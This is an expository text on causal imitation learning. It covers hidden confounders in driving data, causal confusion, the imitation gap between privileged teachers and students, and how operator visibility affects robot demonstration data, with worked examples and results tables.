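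The test is a version of the backdoor criterion, a standard tool for finding causal effects. First erase every arrow that leaves the action. Whatever still connects action and reward must then come from the reasons behind the action. Next, choose a set of variables that the learner will be able to see when it acts, and hold them fixed. This cuts any connection that runs through one of them as a common cause or as a link in a chain. A common effect of two variables behaves in the opposite way, because it connects them only if one holds it, or something it influences, fixed. If no connection remains, the set passes, and the learner can safely copy how often the driver takes each action given those variables. In symbols, the set $\mathbf{Z}$ passes if

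$$(Y \perp X \mid \mathbf{Z}) \ \text{ in the diagram without the arrows out of } X,$$

where $\perp$ means that nothing connects the two. Zhang and colleagues prove that the driver's performance is imitable if and only if some set passes.

In the tail-light example, the light influences both the action and the reward, which connects them. Only holding the light fixed would remove this connection. The learner can't see the light, so no set of variables it observes passes the test.

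Suppose the light affects the driver but not the reward. The front car's lamp might flicker because of a loose wire, and the driver behind eases off each time. Removing the arrow from $L$ to $Y$ leaves only connections that pass through $Z$, and holding $Z$ fixed blocks them all. The clone eases off as often as the driver in the same traffic, but at different moments. Since the flicker means nothing, the timing doesn't matter, and the clone's rewards have the same distribution as the driver's.

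Passing the test guarantees that the clone does as well as the driver, but the driver may not do very well. If the reward equation in the binary example becomes $Y = X \oplus Z$, the driver and the clone both average 0.5, although always choosing the opposite of $Z$ would earn 1.

Sometimes the learner has to ignore something it can see. In an experiment based on highD, Zhang and colleagues added a car in the left-hand lane whose braking the drone could record. The drone could not record the tail light, which influenced both the demonstrator and the left-hand driver, or the weather, which influenced the left-hand driver and the reward. The demonstrator ignored the weather, but a clone that responds to the left-hand car indirectly responds to the weather too, which changes its rewards. The clone that used only the front car's speed almost exactly reproduced the distribution of the demonstrator's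 rewards, at a distance of 0.0018, compared with 0.2937 for the clone that also used the left-hand car.

Even if no set passes, the learner can sometimes use the recorded numbers to find a policy that matches the expert. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a hidden cause affects both action and reward. Under some equations that fit the diagram, every policy earns 0.5 while the expert earns 1. Under others, the expert succeeds 82 per cent of the time, and so does a policy that always picks $X = 0$. The learner can discover that this policy matches the expert if the recording includes both the reward and an intermediate result through which the action has its whole effect. From these, it can calculate how often each action would succeed if the learner chose it, then look for a policy that succeeds as often as the expert did. If the recording omits the reward, the learner can sometimes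 use another recorded result instead.

*Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) gives another driving example, in which imitation is impossible because the imitator can't see the speed limit. The paper also covers influences that disappear in some circumstances. For instance, a speed limit hardly matters to a driver stuck in traffic.

### What a known sensor adds

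All this assumes the footage contains no trace of the light. If there is even a poor trace, a learner that knows how the camera distorts the light may be able to recover the driver's policy.

Suppose that the tail light of the car in front is on 10 per cent of the time and that the driver brakes exactly when it is on. Some pixels at the back of that car look bright in 70 per cent of frames when the light is on and, because of reflections, in 20 per cent when it is off. These rates are known from measurements on a test track. In the footage, the driver brakes in 28 per cent of the bright frames and 4 per cent of the dark ones, and so seems to take little notice of the light.

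Etesami and Geiger's linear equations correct this. Let $b_{\text{on}}$ be the share of all frames in which the light is on and the driver brakes, and $b_{\text{off}}$ the share in which the light is off and the driver brakes. Bright frames with braking make up 7 per cent of the footage and dark frames with braking 3 per cent, so

$$0.7\,b_{\text{on}} + 0.2\,b_{\text{off}} = 0.07, \qquad 0.3\,b_{\text{on}} + 0.8\,b_{\text{off}} = 0.03.$$

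The only solution is $b_{\text{on}} = 0.10$ and $b_{\text{off}} = 0$. The light is on 10 per cent of the time, so this solution means the driver always brakes when it is on and never brakes otherwise.

They also propose a shortcut that averages the recorded behaviour over the readings each true state would produce. It is easier to compute, but here it would imply that the driver brakes for 21 per cent of lit indicators. Its error depends on how much the demonstrator's view reveals about the action beyond what the footage shows, which is a lot in this example.

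If the pixels are equally bright whether the light is on or off, the two equations reduce to $b_{\text{on}} + b_{\text{off}} = 0.10$. The driver may brake only when the indicator is lit, only when it is unlit, or in both cases. Etesami and Geiger's algorithm finds the endpoints of this range, but choosing a point between them requires an assumption about drivers. In a simulation of the lane-change scene, where the recording held only a noisy measurement of the demonstrator's speed, they made such an assumption by restricting how the policy could respond to the indicator, then picked a solution that fit. Their simulated car could also see the indicator once it was driving, and knowing the driver's policy would have been of little use otherwise.

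The method could not be tested on real tail lights because highD has no record of them to check the answers against. The experiment instead used pairs of cars from highD, with the measurements distorted in a known way. The goal was to recover how the front car's acceleration affects the acceleration of the car behind 1.5 seconds later. With enough data, the exact method beat the shortcut. This is good evidence that the method can undo a known distortion, but little evidence that it works when the light is missing from the data altogether.

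### A light the learner should ignore

A learner can also go wrong because it observes too much. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive from the same demonstrations. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second can drive. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, so it treats an effect of braking as its cause.

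This mistake causes few errors on the demonstrations. Suppose a 1,000-frame recording contains one 30-frame stretch of braking, and the light follows one frame behind the pedal. The rule "brake when the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of braking and the first frame after it ends, so it is 99.8 per cent accurate. But when the network is driving, the light is off at the start, so the network never brakes and the light never comes on.

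To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the demonstrator's previous action to what the learner could see in two simple control tasks and three Atari games. In the games, they showed it as a small symbol on the screen. Policies with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as policies without it, or never did. In Pong, the policy that could see the symbol predicted unseen demonstrations better but played worse.

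They also cited driving experiments by Wang and colleagues in the video game GTA V. Policies given the car's past positions predicted the demonstrations better than policies without them, but covered about half the distance and needed more than twice as many interventions.

Masking the dashboard works if someone knows that the dashboard is the problem. For other cases, de Haan and colleagues trained a single network that could act with any subset of its inputs switched off. They then searched for the right subset by letting the network act and measuring its total reward, or by asking the expert what to do in situations where the choice of subset most affected the network's action. On the two control tasks, both approaches found the true causes, and the reward-based search took only tens of trial runs. In the Atari games, trial runs helped but asking the expert didn't. The method needs inputs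 that represent separate things, which pixels don't, so for the games another network first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers. As of 2019, the team had tested the method only in these simple settings.

This kind of experiment works because the learner already observes what it needs and only has to stop using some of its other observations. In the binary tail-light example, trying every policy would show only that they all earn 0.5.

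The confusion can also affect learners that infer rewards. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study of three robot tasks in which learners inferred reward functions from people's choices between pairs of trajectories. The learned reward functions relied on the wrong features even after many comparisons.

Driving systems still have this problem. According to *CausalVAD* (2026), a planner may learn to slow down at every junction if other cars in its training data brake mostly at junctions. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tested 13 vision-language models, ten of them built for driving. When the test changed a premise about the scene, most models either overreacted or kept their original trajectory. Performance in language was uncorrelated with performance in action, so a good explanation did not indicate good driving. In November 2026, *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*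 still described such shortcuts as an open challenge.

### Noise that even the demonstrator can't see

A driver can see the tail light. Other hidden confounders escape the demonstrator as well, and they need a different remedy. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, put both into one equation for the recorded action at time $t$:

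$$a_t = \pi_E(s_t, u^o_t) + u^\varepsilon_t.$$

$\pi_E$ is the expert's policy and $s_t$ is the recorded state. The expert sees $u^o_t$ and acts on it, but the recording omits it. Nobody sees $u^\varepsilon_t$, which disturbs both the state and the action. In the airline example, the pricing experts know about holidays and events that are missing from the data, and fluctuating operating costs change the final prices without the experts' knowledge.

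For example, the unseen noise misleads a clone of a pilot flying a small drone in gusty wind. A gust pushes the drone left and, while it lasts, adds a leftward push to each recorded movement. In the data, the drone therefore tends to move left when it is already too far left, so the clone learns to steer left there, although the pilot was steering right.

The remedy relies on gusts not lasting long. If the wind now is unrelated to the wind $k$ steps ago, then the history up to that point, $h_{t-k}$, is unrelated to the current gust. But it still helps to predict where the drone is now. Economists call such a variable an instrument. The algorithm of Shao and colleagues, DML-IL, first learns to predict the recent past and present from the older history. It then fits a policy $\pi_h$ to these predictions, so that its errors average zero given the older history:

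$$\mathbb{E}[a_t - \pi_h(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}] = 0.$$

Instruments do nothing for what the expert alone can see. For that, the learner needs the missing variable itself or has to infer it from the history, and $\pi_h$ uses the history for this reason. Their bound on the imitation gap separates the two problems. For a task of $T$ steps,

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi_h) \le T^2\,(c\,\varepsilon\,\nu + 2\delta).$$

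The term $\varepsilon$ is the error in fitting the equation above, $\nu$ is larger for weaker instruments, and $c$ depends on the noise. More data can reduce $\varepsilon$. The term $\delta$ measures how much of the expert's private information the history leaves unknown, and more data about the same variables does not reduce it.

Shao and colleagues tested DML-IL on simulated ticket pricing and on three simulated walking robots. Only the expert knew each robot's target speed, and noise imitating wind disturbed the robots' movements. In both settings, ordinary cloning failed, and so did cloning with access to the history, because the noise corrupted the information in it. A method that dealt only with the noise did better, and DML-IL did best. Its advantage in ticket pricing almost vanished when the noise lasted 20 steps, because the usable history was then too old to provide much information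 about the season.

These results depend on the assumption that the noise only adds to the action and fades within a known time, which generally can't be verified from the data. Shao and colleagues warn against using the method in healthcare, where hidden influences typically act in more complicated ways.

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) applies the graphical test to longer tasks, where each action needs its own set of safe variables and the sets grow with the history. If influences reach back only a few steps and work the same way throughout the task, the learner can apply the test to a short window and reuse the result at every step.

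In one of their simulations, a four-legged robot crosses a maze in the wind. The demonstrator knows which way the robot is facing, but the learner has only a compass. The wind disturbs the compass and also makes the goal harder to reach. The compass resembles the left-hand car in the highD experiment, and the test excludes the compass. A second simulation uses a humanoid robot, ground tremors and a vibration sensor. The table shows how often each method reached the goal after the wind or tremors had changed. IQ-Learn is a method related to IRL that learns how valuable each action must be for the demonstrator's behaviour to make sense.

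| Task | Demonstrator | Cloning, safe inputs | Cloning, all inputs | IQ-Learn, safe inputs | IQ-Learn, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged, medium maze | 87.6% | 77.9% | 0% | 84.3% | 0% |
| Four-legged, large maze | 55.9% | 39.8% | 0% | 58.9% | 0% |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8% | 10.4% | 5.4% | 19.1% | 2.4% |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0% | 8.0% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 0% |

Leaving out the compass made a big difference for the four-legged robot. The humanoid results are less clear, especially in the large maze, where even the demonstrator rarely succeeded. The simulations were also designed to make the extra sensor misleading.

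When the wind was the same as in the demonstrations, learners that used the compass did about as well as the others, and occasionally better, so testing them under those conditions would not have revealed the problem. The graphical test reveals it in advance, but only if someone already knows which variables influence which, including that the wind affects the compass.

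## A teacher who knows which door is safe

The tail light was left out of the motorway footage by accident, but engineers who train robots in simulation often deliberately let the demonstrator observe more than the learner. A simulator provides the exact position of every object, and a program learns a task much faster from those positions than from camera images. So the engineers first train a teacher on this privileged information by reinforcement learning, in which the teacher tries actions and favours those that earn reward. They then train a student, which has only the real robot's sensors, to copy the teacher.

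This often works. Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, cite a 2019 driving system whose teacher had the road layout and the positions of all other traffic, while the student drove from images. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, list further successes with four-legged robots that walk over difficult ground, and *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) adds humanoid robots that work from a colour camera. The method succeeds because it separates learning to act from learning to see. The teacher learns what to do with all the relevant information available, and the student only has to infer that information from its images. For instance, the student can infer how fast a robot is moving from a few images in a row, though not from a single one.

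Trouble starts when the student's sensors can't supply the missing fact in time.

### Four doors

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a task called Poisoned Doors. In the four-door version, door 1 opens only with a code, which never changes, and gives a reward of 1. The other three doors open without a code. One of them gives a reward of 2 and the other two give −2, and the door with the reward of 2 is chosen at random each round.

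A teacher who knows where the prize is opens that door and earns 2. An agent who doesn't know would average $(2-2-2)/3 = -0.67$ by picking a free door, so it should learn the code and earn 1. In the demonstrations, the teacher opens doors 2, 3 and 4 equally often and never touches door 1. A student that copies the teacher can't tell the rounds apart, so it opens one of those three doors at random and averages $-0.67$, which is worse than typing a wrong code and earning nothing. With ten doors, the student would average $-1.56$, while the teacher would still earn 2.

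### Why copying averages the teacher's behaviour

Weihs and colleagues prove that this happens whenever a student imitates a teacher who sees more. If $S$ is the full state and $o$ is what the student observes of it, the best possible copy is

$$\pi_{\text{student}}(a \mid o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a \mid S) \mid o\right].$$

The student has to give the same probabilities in all states that look the same to it, so we can group those states. Behaviour cloning penalises the student by $-\log$ of the probability it gave to the teacher's action. Because the student's probabilities are the same throughout a group, the total penalty there depends only on those probabilities and how often the teacher takes each action. By Gibbs' inequality, the penalty is lowest when the probabilities match the teacher's action frequencies. The student therefore reproduces the teacher's average behaviour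 over everything the student can't see. As with the tail light, a larger network wouldn't help. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves the same result for language models whose teacher can see the answer.

With four doors, the average is one third for each free door, and the penalty is $-\log\frac{1}{3} = 1.10$. A student that tried the coded door half the time would raise its penalty to 1.79. A student that always chose the coded door, its best strategy, would have an infinite penalty because it would give zero probability to everything the teacher does.

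Averaging can also stop a student from searching properly. Suppose the student starts in the middle of a corridor, ten steps from each end, with the goal at one end, and can see one step ahead. It should walk towards one end until it can see whether the goal is there, and turn round if not, which takes 19 steps on average. The teacher knows where the goal is and walks straight to it, left half the time and right half the time. If training covers all positions evenly, the student learns to choose its direction by coin flip at every step until it can see an end, and takes 91 steps on average to reach the goal.

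In a two-dimensional version of this task, Weihs and colleagues varied how far the teacher and the student could see. Students typically came close to the best possible performance when both saw equally far, but did much worse when the teacher saw even slightly farther.

### What a learner looking for motives would conclude

Weihs and colleagues study copying rather than IRL, but their example can also show how an IRL learner misattributes motive. Suppose the learner watches 300 rounds in which the teacher opens each of the three free doors 100 times and never opens the coded door. The learner assumes that the teacher can't tell the free doors apart either. Under the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$, a difference in reward equals a difference in log frequency, so the free doors look equally good and the coded door looks infinitely worse. If we keep the estimate finite by adding one imaginary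 opening of each door, the coded door comes out $\log 101 = 4.6$ units below the others, although it is actually 1.67 units above them for anyone without the teacher's knowledge.

The learner might instead know the reward for the coded door and the penalty for a bad door, and need to infer only the value of the prize. A gamble with a one-in-three chance of success would make sense only if the prize were worth more than 7, since $(7-2-2)/3 = 1$. The prize is actually worth 2, so the learner would overestimate how much the teacher wants it by failing to account for the teacher knowing where it is.

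The recording does contain a clue if it shows what was behind each door, because the teacher never loses. Someone who was guessing would have only a 1 in 243 chance of winning five rounds in a row. A learner that allowed for private information would soon conclude that the teacher's wins weren't luck.

In *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024) produced a similar error in a small simulation. Their expert heads for a place worth 2 and prefers a route that avoids a penalty of 1, but that route is available in only one case out of ten, and only the expert knows when. Because the expert usually took the penalised route, standard IRL learned rewards that favoured that route, much as the neighbour decided that the woman liked walking. The researchers then had the algorithm infer which situation the expert had been in for each demonstration. A policy trained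 on the resulting rewards did as well as one trained on the true rewards. But they made this inference easy by giving the algorithm the correct formula for it.

### Copying only where copying is possible

A student that understands what the teacher wants still doesn't know which door to open. ADVISOR, the method of Weihs and colleagues, has the student imitate the teacher where it can and learn from reward elsewhere. To find out where it can, the method trains a second, auxiliary policy on the same observations by imitation alone. In each state it measures the distance $d(s)$ between the teacher's action probabilities and the auxiliary policy's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. The student then minimises

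$$w(s)\cdot\text{imitation loss} + (1-w(s))\cdot\text{reward loss}, \qquad w(s) = e^{-\alpha d(s)}.$$

At the four doors, the auxiliary policy gives each free door a probability of one third while the teacher is certain, so $d = \log 3$ and $w = 3^{-\alpha}$. The smallest $\alpha$ that Weihs and colleagues tried on this task was 4, which makes the weight on imitation 1/81, so reward determines which door the student chooses. At the keypad, the correct next digit is the same in every round, so the auxiliary policy can learn it, $d$ falls to almost zero, and imitation gets almost all the weight. This probably explains how ADVISOR found a code with 59,049 possibilities that reinforcement learning alone did not find.

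The table compares the methods on four tasks. In the lava task, the student must cross a dark grid without stepping in lava. The student can switch on a light, but the teacher doesn't need one and never demonstrates the switch. The first two columns show average rewards for the best version of each type of method, with the best of ten random settings. A reward of 1 is the best an uninformed student can expect in the door task and the maximum in the lava task. The last two columns show how often a simulated robot succeeded in realistic indoor scenes.

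| Method | Four doors | Dark lava grid | Reach a given point | Find an object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0 | 0 | 79.0% | 31.6% |
| Imitation only | −0.59 | 0 | 76.7% | 13.6% |
| Other combinations of the two | −0.17 | 0 | 78.2% | 19.8% |
| ADVISOR | 1 | 0.80 | 88.2% | 29.9% |

Weihs and colleagues designed the first two tasks to expose the imitation gap, so the indoor tasks are a fairer test. In those, ADVISOR clearly helped the robot reach a given point. When the robot had to search for an object, learning from reward alone eventually succeeded slightly more often than ADVISOR, although ADVISOR's success rate was about twice as high after a tenth of the training. Some of ADVISOR's advantage is also unrelated to the gap. In the two-dimensional corridor task, when teacher and student could both see five squares, ADVISOR came within 5 per cent of the optimum in all 25 runs, while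 cloning did so in only 52 per cent. Weihs and colleagues suspect this is because learning from reward makes the student explore more widely early on.

A common alternative is to imitate first and learn from reward later. This works poorly in the four-door task because a student that has learned never to open door 1 has almost no chance of discovering the code. Even ADVISOR scored only about −0.1 when it started with a period of imitation.

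ADVISOR needs a reward signal during training and a teacher that can respond in any state the student reaches. It is also limited because $w$ measures whether the student can copy an action, not whether it should. Suppose a building has a map at the entrance, and the teacher always walks past it because it already knows the way. The student can copy this perfectly, so $w$ is close to 1 there. The student then walks past the map too and gets lost at the first fork.

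### Putting a price on finding out

Often nobody can write down a reward. Vuorio and colleagues imagine a robot that learns fruit picking from people, who judge ripeness partly by touch. A robot with only a camera should turn a fruit it is unsure about to see the other side, but people never demonstrate this because they don't need to.

The main example is a version of a classic problem with two doors. Opening the door with gold behind it gives a reward of 10, and opening the one with a tiger gives −100. Listening gives a hint about where the tiger is, with a reward of −1. The expert already knows where the tiger is, so it never listens. A student that copies the expert doesn't listen either, so it opens a door at random and averages −45. A student with perfect hearing could listen once and end up with 9 (ignoring the discount on later rewards).

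IRL can infer from the demonstrations that gold is good and tigers are bad. It can't infer the penalty for listening, since the expert never listens, and it may treat every unvisited state as equally bad. Vuorio and colleagues therefore have the designer supply a prior for the reward for exploring. Their method first infers rewards from the demonstrations, then sets the reward of each exploratory state to $k\,r_{\max}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward and the designer's prior is a probability distribution over $k$. Finally, it looks for the policy that earns the most reward on average, given these rewards and the student's changing belief about which door is safe.

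To see what $k$ does, suppose that each hint is right 85 per cent of the time. After one hint, opening the door that seems safe is worth −6.5 on average, because the penalty for finding the tiger is so large. If one door leads by two hints, opening it is worth 6.7, and if it leads by three, 9.4. When the penalty for listening is 1 ($k = -0.1$), the best policy is to wait for a lead of three. When the penalty is 3 ($k = -0.3$), a lead of two is enough. If $k = 1$, listening earns the same reward as finding the gold, so the student never opens a door.

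Vuorio and colleagues found this pattern in their simulations. As the average of $k$ rose towards 1, the student listened longer and found the gold more often, but at exactly 1 it only listened. They also tested a larger maze, which the student saw as an image. There, a student without the prior chose its first door at random, while one with a moderate prior did about as well as one trained on a hand-written reward.

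The method needs no reward signal, but it needs a simulator and someone who knows which states are safe to explore and roughly how much the learner loses by exploring. In the four-door example, that person would have to supply the value of the coded door, because no demonstration shows what is behind it.

### Working out the hidden fact along the way

Sometimes the student can gradually learn what the teacher knows. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, study tasks in which the hidden fact stays the same for a whole episode and affects what the student observes. A student with a memory could then work out the hidden fact and behave like the teacher from that point on, but whether it does depends on how it trains.

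Their simplest example has five buttons, one of which is correct for the whole episode. The expert knows which one. After each press, a light indicates right or wrong, but the light is sometimes wrong. Suppose it is wrong 30 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the expert presses the correct button 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise presses one of the other four at random. The student has to start with a guess. It presses button 1, and the light indicates "wrong".

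A student cloned from the expert's recordings now becomes more confident in button 1. In the recordings, whoever pressed button 1 usually did so because it was correct, and the student treats its own press as the same kind of evidence. For each possible correct button $c$, it calculates

$$P(c \mid \text{history}) \propto P(c)\prod_i \pi_E(a_i \mid c)\; P(\text{light}_i \mid a_i, c),$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. For button 1 the product is $0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.27$, and for each of the others it is $0.025 \times 0.7 = 0.0175$. The student therefore gives button 1 a probability of 79 per cent and will probably press it again. But its first press was a guess and is evidence of nothing, so the factor $\pi_E$ shouldn't be there. Without it, the probability is 10 per cent.

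Swamy and colleagues call this latching. In one of their settings, the cloned student was still right only one time in five after 2,000 presses. Cloning works when the light is informative enough to outweigh the false evidence from the student's own presses. Near that threshold, a small change in how reliable the expert or the light is can turn success into failure.

The remedy is on-policy training, in which the student learns from situations its own actions produced. In the DAgger algorithm, for example, the student acts and the teacher labels each situation with the action the teacher would have taken. The training data then contain the student's wrong guesses along with the teacher's corrections, and the student learns to pay attention to the light. In the button task, on-policy training matched the expert in every setting except the one where the light was right exactly half the time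 and so carried no information.

Swamy and colleagues also tested two simulated running robots whose target speed only the expert knew from the start. One student could tell only whether it was running faster or slower than the target, and the other learned the target after 200 steps. Giving the students a memory of the last five steps made cloning worse. With DAgger, the memory caused no such decline and eventually helped the students predict the expert's actions.

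For on-policy training, they prove that the student's average reward approaches the expert's as the episode gets longer, under two main conditions. The student's observations must eventually reveal the hidden fact, and the student must be able to recover from early mistakes. The tail light on the motorway fails the first condition if its changes leave no lasting trace. The four doors fail the second, because opening a door ends the round. On-policy training also requires either a teacher to consult or an environment to practise in.

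### Training the teacher to suit the student

When the teacher is a program, its designers can change the teacher instead. Messikommer and colleagues train both together and take away some of the teacher's reward wherever the student can't predict what it will do. In simplified form, the teacher maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \left(r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_S)\right)\right],$$

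where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's action probabilities. At the four doors, a teacher that always takes the prize gets $2 - 1.10\lambda$ if the student copies it as well as possible. A teacher that always uses the code gets 1, because the student can copy that exactly. The code is therefore better for the teacher once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.91.

In the first experiment, a path runs through a field of lava, and only the teacher can tell the path from the lava. An ordinary teacher took the path, and students that copied it failed. The adapted teacher went around the whole field, and its student reached the goal in every test.

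A harder task was to fly a simulated quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors, between pillars. The ordinary teacher knew where the pillars were and had no reason to point the camera at them. The adapted teacher learned to face the direction of flight, which kept the pillars in the student's view. Its students succeeded in 46 per cent of flights, compared with 8 per cent for DAgger and 5 per cent for cloning, although all the teachers succeeded in over 98 per cent. Most of this improvement came from having the teacher and student share the last part of their networks, which Messikommer and colleagues found brought the success rate to 38 per cent on its own. The further 8 points are weak evidence for adapting the teacher, because each method had only three training runs and the results varied a good deal between them.

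A task in which a robot arm opens a drawer provides better evidence. The adapted teacher learned to keep the arm from blocking the camera's view of the handle. Its students succeeded between 77 and 95 per cent of the time, depending on $\lambda$, compared with 61 per cent without the adaptation.

*RAIL* criticises this approach for changing the teacher's objective and for being sensitive to the choice of $\lambda$, though in the drawer task every value tried improved results. RAIL leaves the reward unchanged and restricts the teacher's information. One network encodes the teacher's observations and another the student's. Training pulls together the two encodings of the same moment and pushes apart those of different moments, so that the encodings keep mainly what both teacher and student can observe. The teacher learns to act from its encoding alone, and the finished policy runs on the student's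 encoding.

The aim is for the teacher's action $a^T$ to satisfy

$$a^T \perp o^T \mid o^S,$$

which means that once we know the student's observation $o^S$, the teacher's observation $o^T$ tells us nothing more about the action. If this holds, the imitation gap is zero. RAIL also prevents the reward from influencing the encoders, since otherwise they would let the teacher's private information back in to earn more. In several simulated environments, RAIL's students did better than those of other methods and better than reinforcement learning directly from the student's observations. The restriction has a price, however. At the four doors, a RAIL teacher wouldn't know where the prize was and would have to discover the code by trial and error.

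Both methods depend on being able to retrain the teacher, which rules out recordings of people.

### When copying beats learning without a teacher

Copying an informed teacher is usually faster than reinforcement learning from images, but the student may end up worse. Song and colleagues compared the two on simulated walking tasks with a two-legged walker, a dog and a humanoid. The student saw the last three camera frames. When the robots moved exactly as commanded, DAgger performed best on all three tasks and trained faster than reinforcement learning. Cloning from fixed recordings did about as well only on the easier tasks.

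The researchers then added random noise to the robots' movements. As the noise increased, reinforcement learning gained on DAgger and eventually overtook it. More camera frames sometimes helped reinforcement learning further but did not help DAgger.

They explain this with a simplified model in which each image identifies the state of the world, except that with a small probability $\delta$ it may mislead. If movements are predictable, a student can combine its images, and its uncertainty soon almost disappears. With enough frames, the total loss from copying is then of order $\delta$, however long the task. If movements are random, old images are less informative about the current state. In the extreme case where the state is reshuffled at every step, a student with $\delta = 0.01$ misjudges about five states in a 500-step task, and remembering more images doesn't help. The teacher never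 has such doubts, so its demonstrations don't show how to act under them. Reinforcement learning can find which action works best on average when the student is unsure.

Walking robots are a favourable case for copying, because their images usually show most of what the teacher knows. Song and colleagues did not study tasks in which the student must first look for information, such as the tiger task.

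They also found that the best teacher for a student isn't always the one that performs best itself. For a student whose world had a noise level of 0.2, they trained teachers at levels from 0.1 to 0.5. Some teachers trained above 0.2 produced better students than the one trained at 0.2, by a wide margin for the humanoid and a small one for the dog. A likely reason is that training with noise makes a policy act similarly in similar states, so the student loses less when it confuses two of them. The advantage disappeared when the student's world had no noise.

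## A robot operator who can see the block

When the demonstrator is a program, engineers can retrain it to suit the learner, but with a human demonstrator they have to change something else, such as what the person can see. Many robots learn from teleoperation, in which a human operator steers the robot through a task while software records its camera images and movements. Behaviour cloning then trains a policy on these recordings. Operators often stand beside the robot and watch it directly, so they can act on things that no camera recorded.

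A mistake in how people collect such data can be expensive. The Chinese robot maker AgiBot has a new subsidiary, Maniformer, to supply this data. Hu (2026), in *AgiBot Unit Maniformer Debuts Data Platform to Address Embodied AI Training Bottleneck*, reports a target of tens of millions of hours for 2026.

### Which hand to reach with

*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, published by Maniformer's researchers in November 2026, includes a simple test of the effect of the operator's extra knowledge. A two-armed robot has to pick up a block with the nearer hand and put it down elsewhere, but the block starts outside the robot's view. The researchers collected demonstrations in three ways, used each set to fine-tune the same general-purpose robot policy, π0.5, and tested each fine-tuned policy in 30 trials.

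| What the operator did | Correct arm | Block picked up and placed |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the block directly and reached for it | 50% | 33% |
| Shared the robot's view, but already knew where the block was and reached for it | 53% | 40% |
| Made the robot lean over and look, then chose an arm | 100% | 60% |

When the operator saw the block directly, the policy did no better than a coin flip. More demonstrations of this kind would not help, because the robot's image before it moves is the same whether the block is on the left or the right. As with the four doors, the policy can only learn the operator's average behaviour, and extra data would only make its estimate of that average more precise. If both sides are equally common, the share of reaches to the left will usually fall between 40 and 60 per cent in 100 demonstrations, and between 49 and 51 per cent in 10,000.

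Giving the operator the robot's view made almost no difference, because the operator's memory of where the block was still provided information the robot lacked. Neither could see the block at the start, but the operator reached for it from memory. The recording therefore still showed the operator choosing an arm before any image that could explain the choice.

When the operator made the robot look first, the image of the block came before the choice, and the policy learned both to look and to choose. It chose the correct arm more often than the shared-view policy, by 47 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 27 to 64). The improvement in completed tasks is less certain, since 18 successes against 12 could easily be chance. Looking first also doesn't seem to have improved the grasp. If every success used the correct arm, then among trials where the policy chose correctly, it completed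 10 of 15 with the direct view, 12 of 16 with the shared view and 18 of 30 after looking.

The experiment used one task and one policy model, and the researchers warn that some of their results come from a single training run. Thirty trials of one trained policy don't show how much the results would change with a second training run. But the first two methods failed because of what the images leave out, so a different model should have the same problem.

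If an operator who knows where the block is always leaned straight towards it, the images wouldn't explain her choice of direction either. A fixed search order avoids this problem. In one task from *Vision in Action* (Xiong, Xu et al., 2025), operators looking for a cup always checked the lower shelf first, and the upper one only if they needed to.

### Driving with only the robot's camera

Matsumoto, Kinjo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Coordinated Visuomotor Box-Pushing from Solo Demonstrations*, compared the two kinds of view in a busier setting. Teams of small wheeled robots had to push 28 boxes into a hole in the middle of a floor 3.5 metres square. Each robot had one forward-facing camera and couldn't communicate with the others. To collect the data, a practised operator drove a single robot with a joystick, either watching the whole floor directly or seeing only the live video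 from the robot's camera. The researchers trained each policy on 20,000 pairs of images and commands, about an hour of driving, and then ran it on teams of 10 and 20 robots.

An operator watching the whole floor can turn the robot towards a box behind it, or stop for another robot coming from the side. In the recording, these turns and stops seem to have no cause. An operator who has only the onboard video misses such opportunities, and their driving may look inefficient to someone with the full view. Even so, all the policies trained on the onboard-video operator's demonstrations substantially outperformed the corresponding policies trained on demonstrations from the operator with the full view.

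This is weaker evidence than the block experiment. Each score is an average of only three runs, and Matsumoto and colleagues report no significance test for the difference between the two views. Because there was only one operator, practice or a change in driving style could also explain part of the improvement.

They also tripled the data collected with the full view. This improved the policy trained among parked robots when 20 robots worked together, probably because the smaller dataset contained too few crowded scenes. It barely helped the policy trained among moving robots, which performed worse than the other policy whichever view the operator had. More data can evidently fix a shortage of examples, even when the operator and the robot see different things.

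### Making the search part of the demonstration

These results support restricting the demonstrator to what the learner can sense. For the operator to still be able to look around, the robot needs a camera that the operator can move. Xiong and colleagues gave the robot a third arm as a neck and mounted a phone on it as the camera. The operator wears a virtual-reality headset that shows only what this camera has captured, and steers the neck by moving their head. To take an object out of a bag, the operator has to open the bag and look inside, and the policy learns these head movements together with the arm movements.

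The robot also had a fixed camera on its chest and one on each wrist. These recorded the same demonstrations, so the team could train policies on different views of them. Over three tasks, with 10 or 20 trials each, the policy that used the moving head camera did 45 per cent better on average than one that used the chest and wrist cameras. The second policy was trained to copy an operator who had seen things its cameras didn't show.

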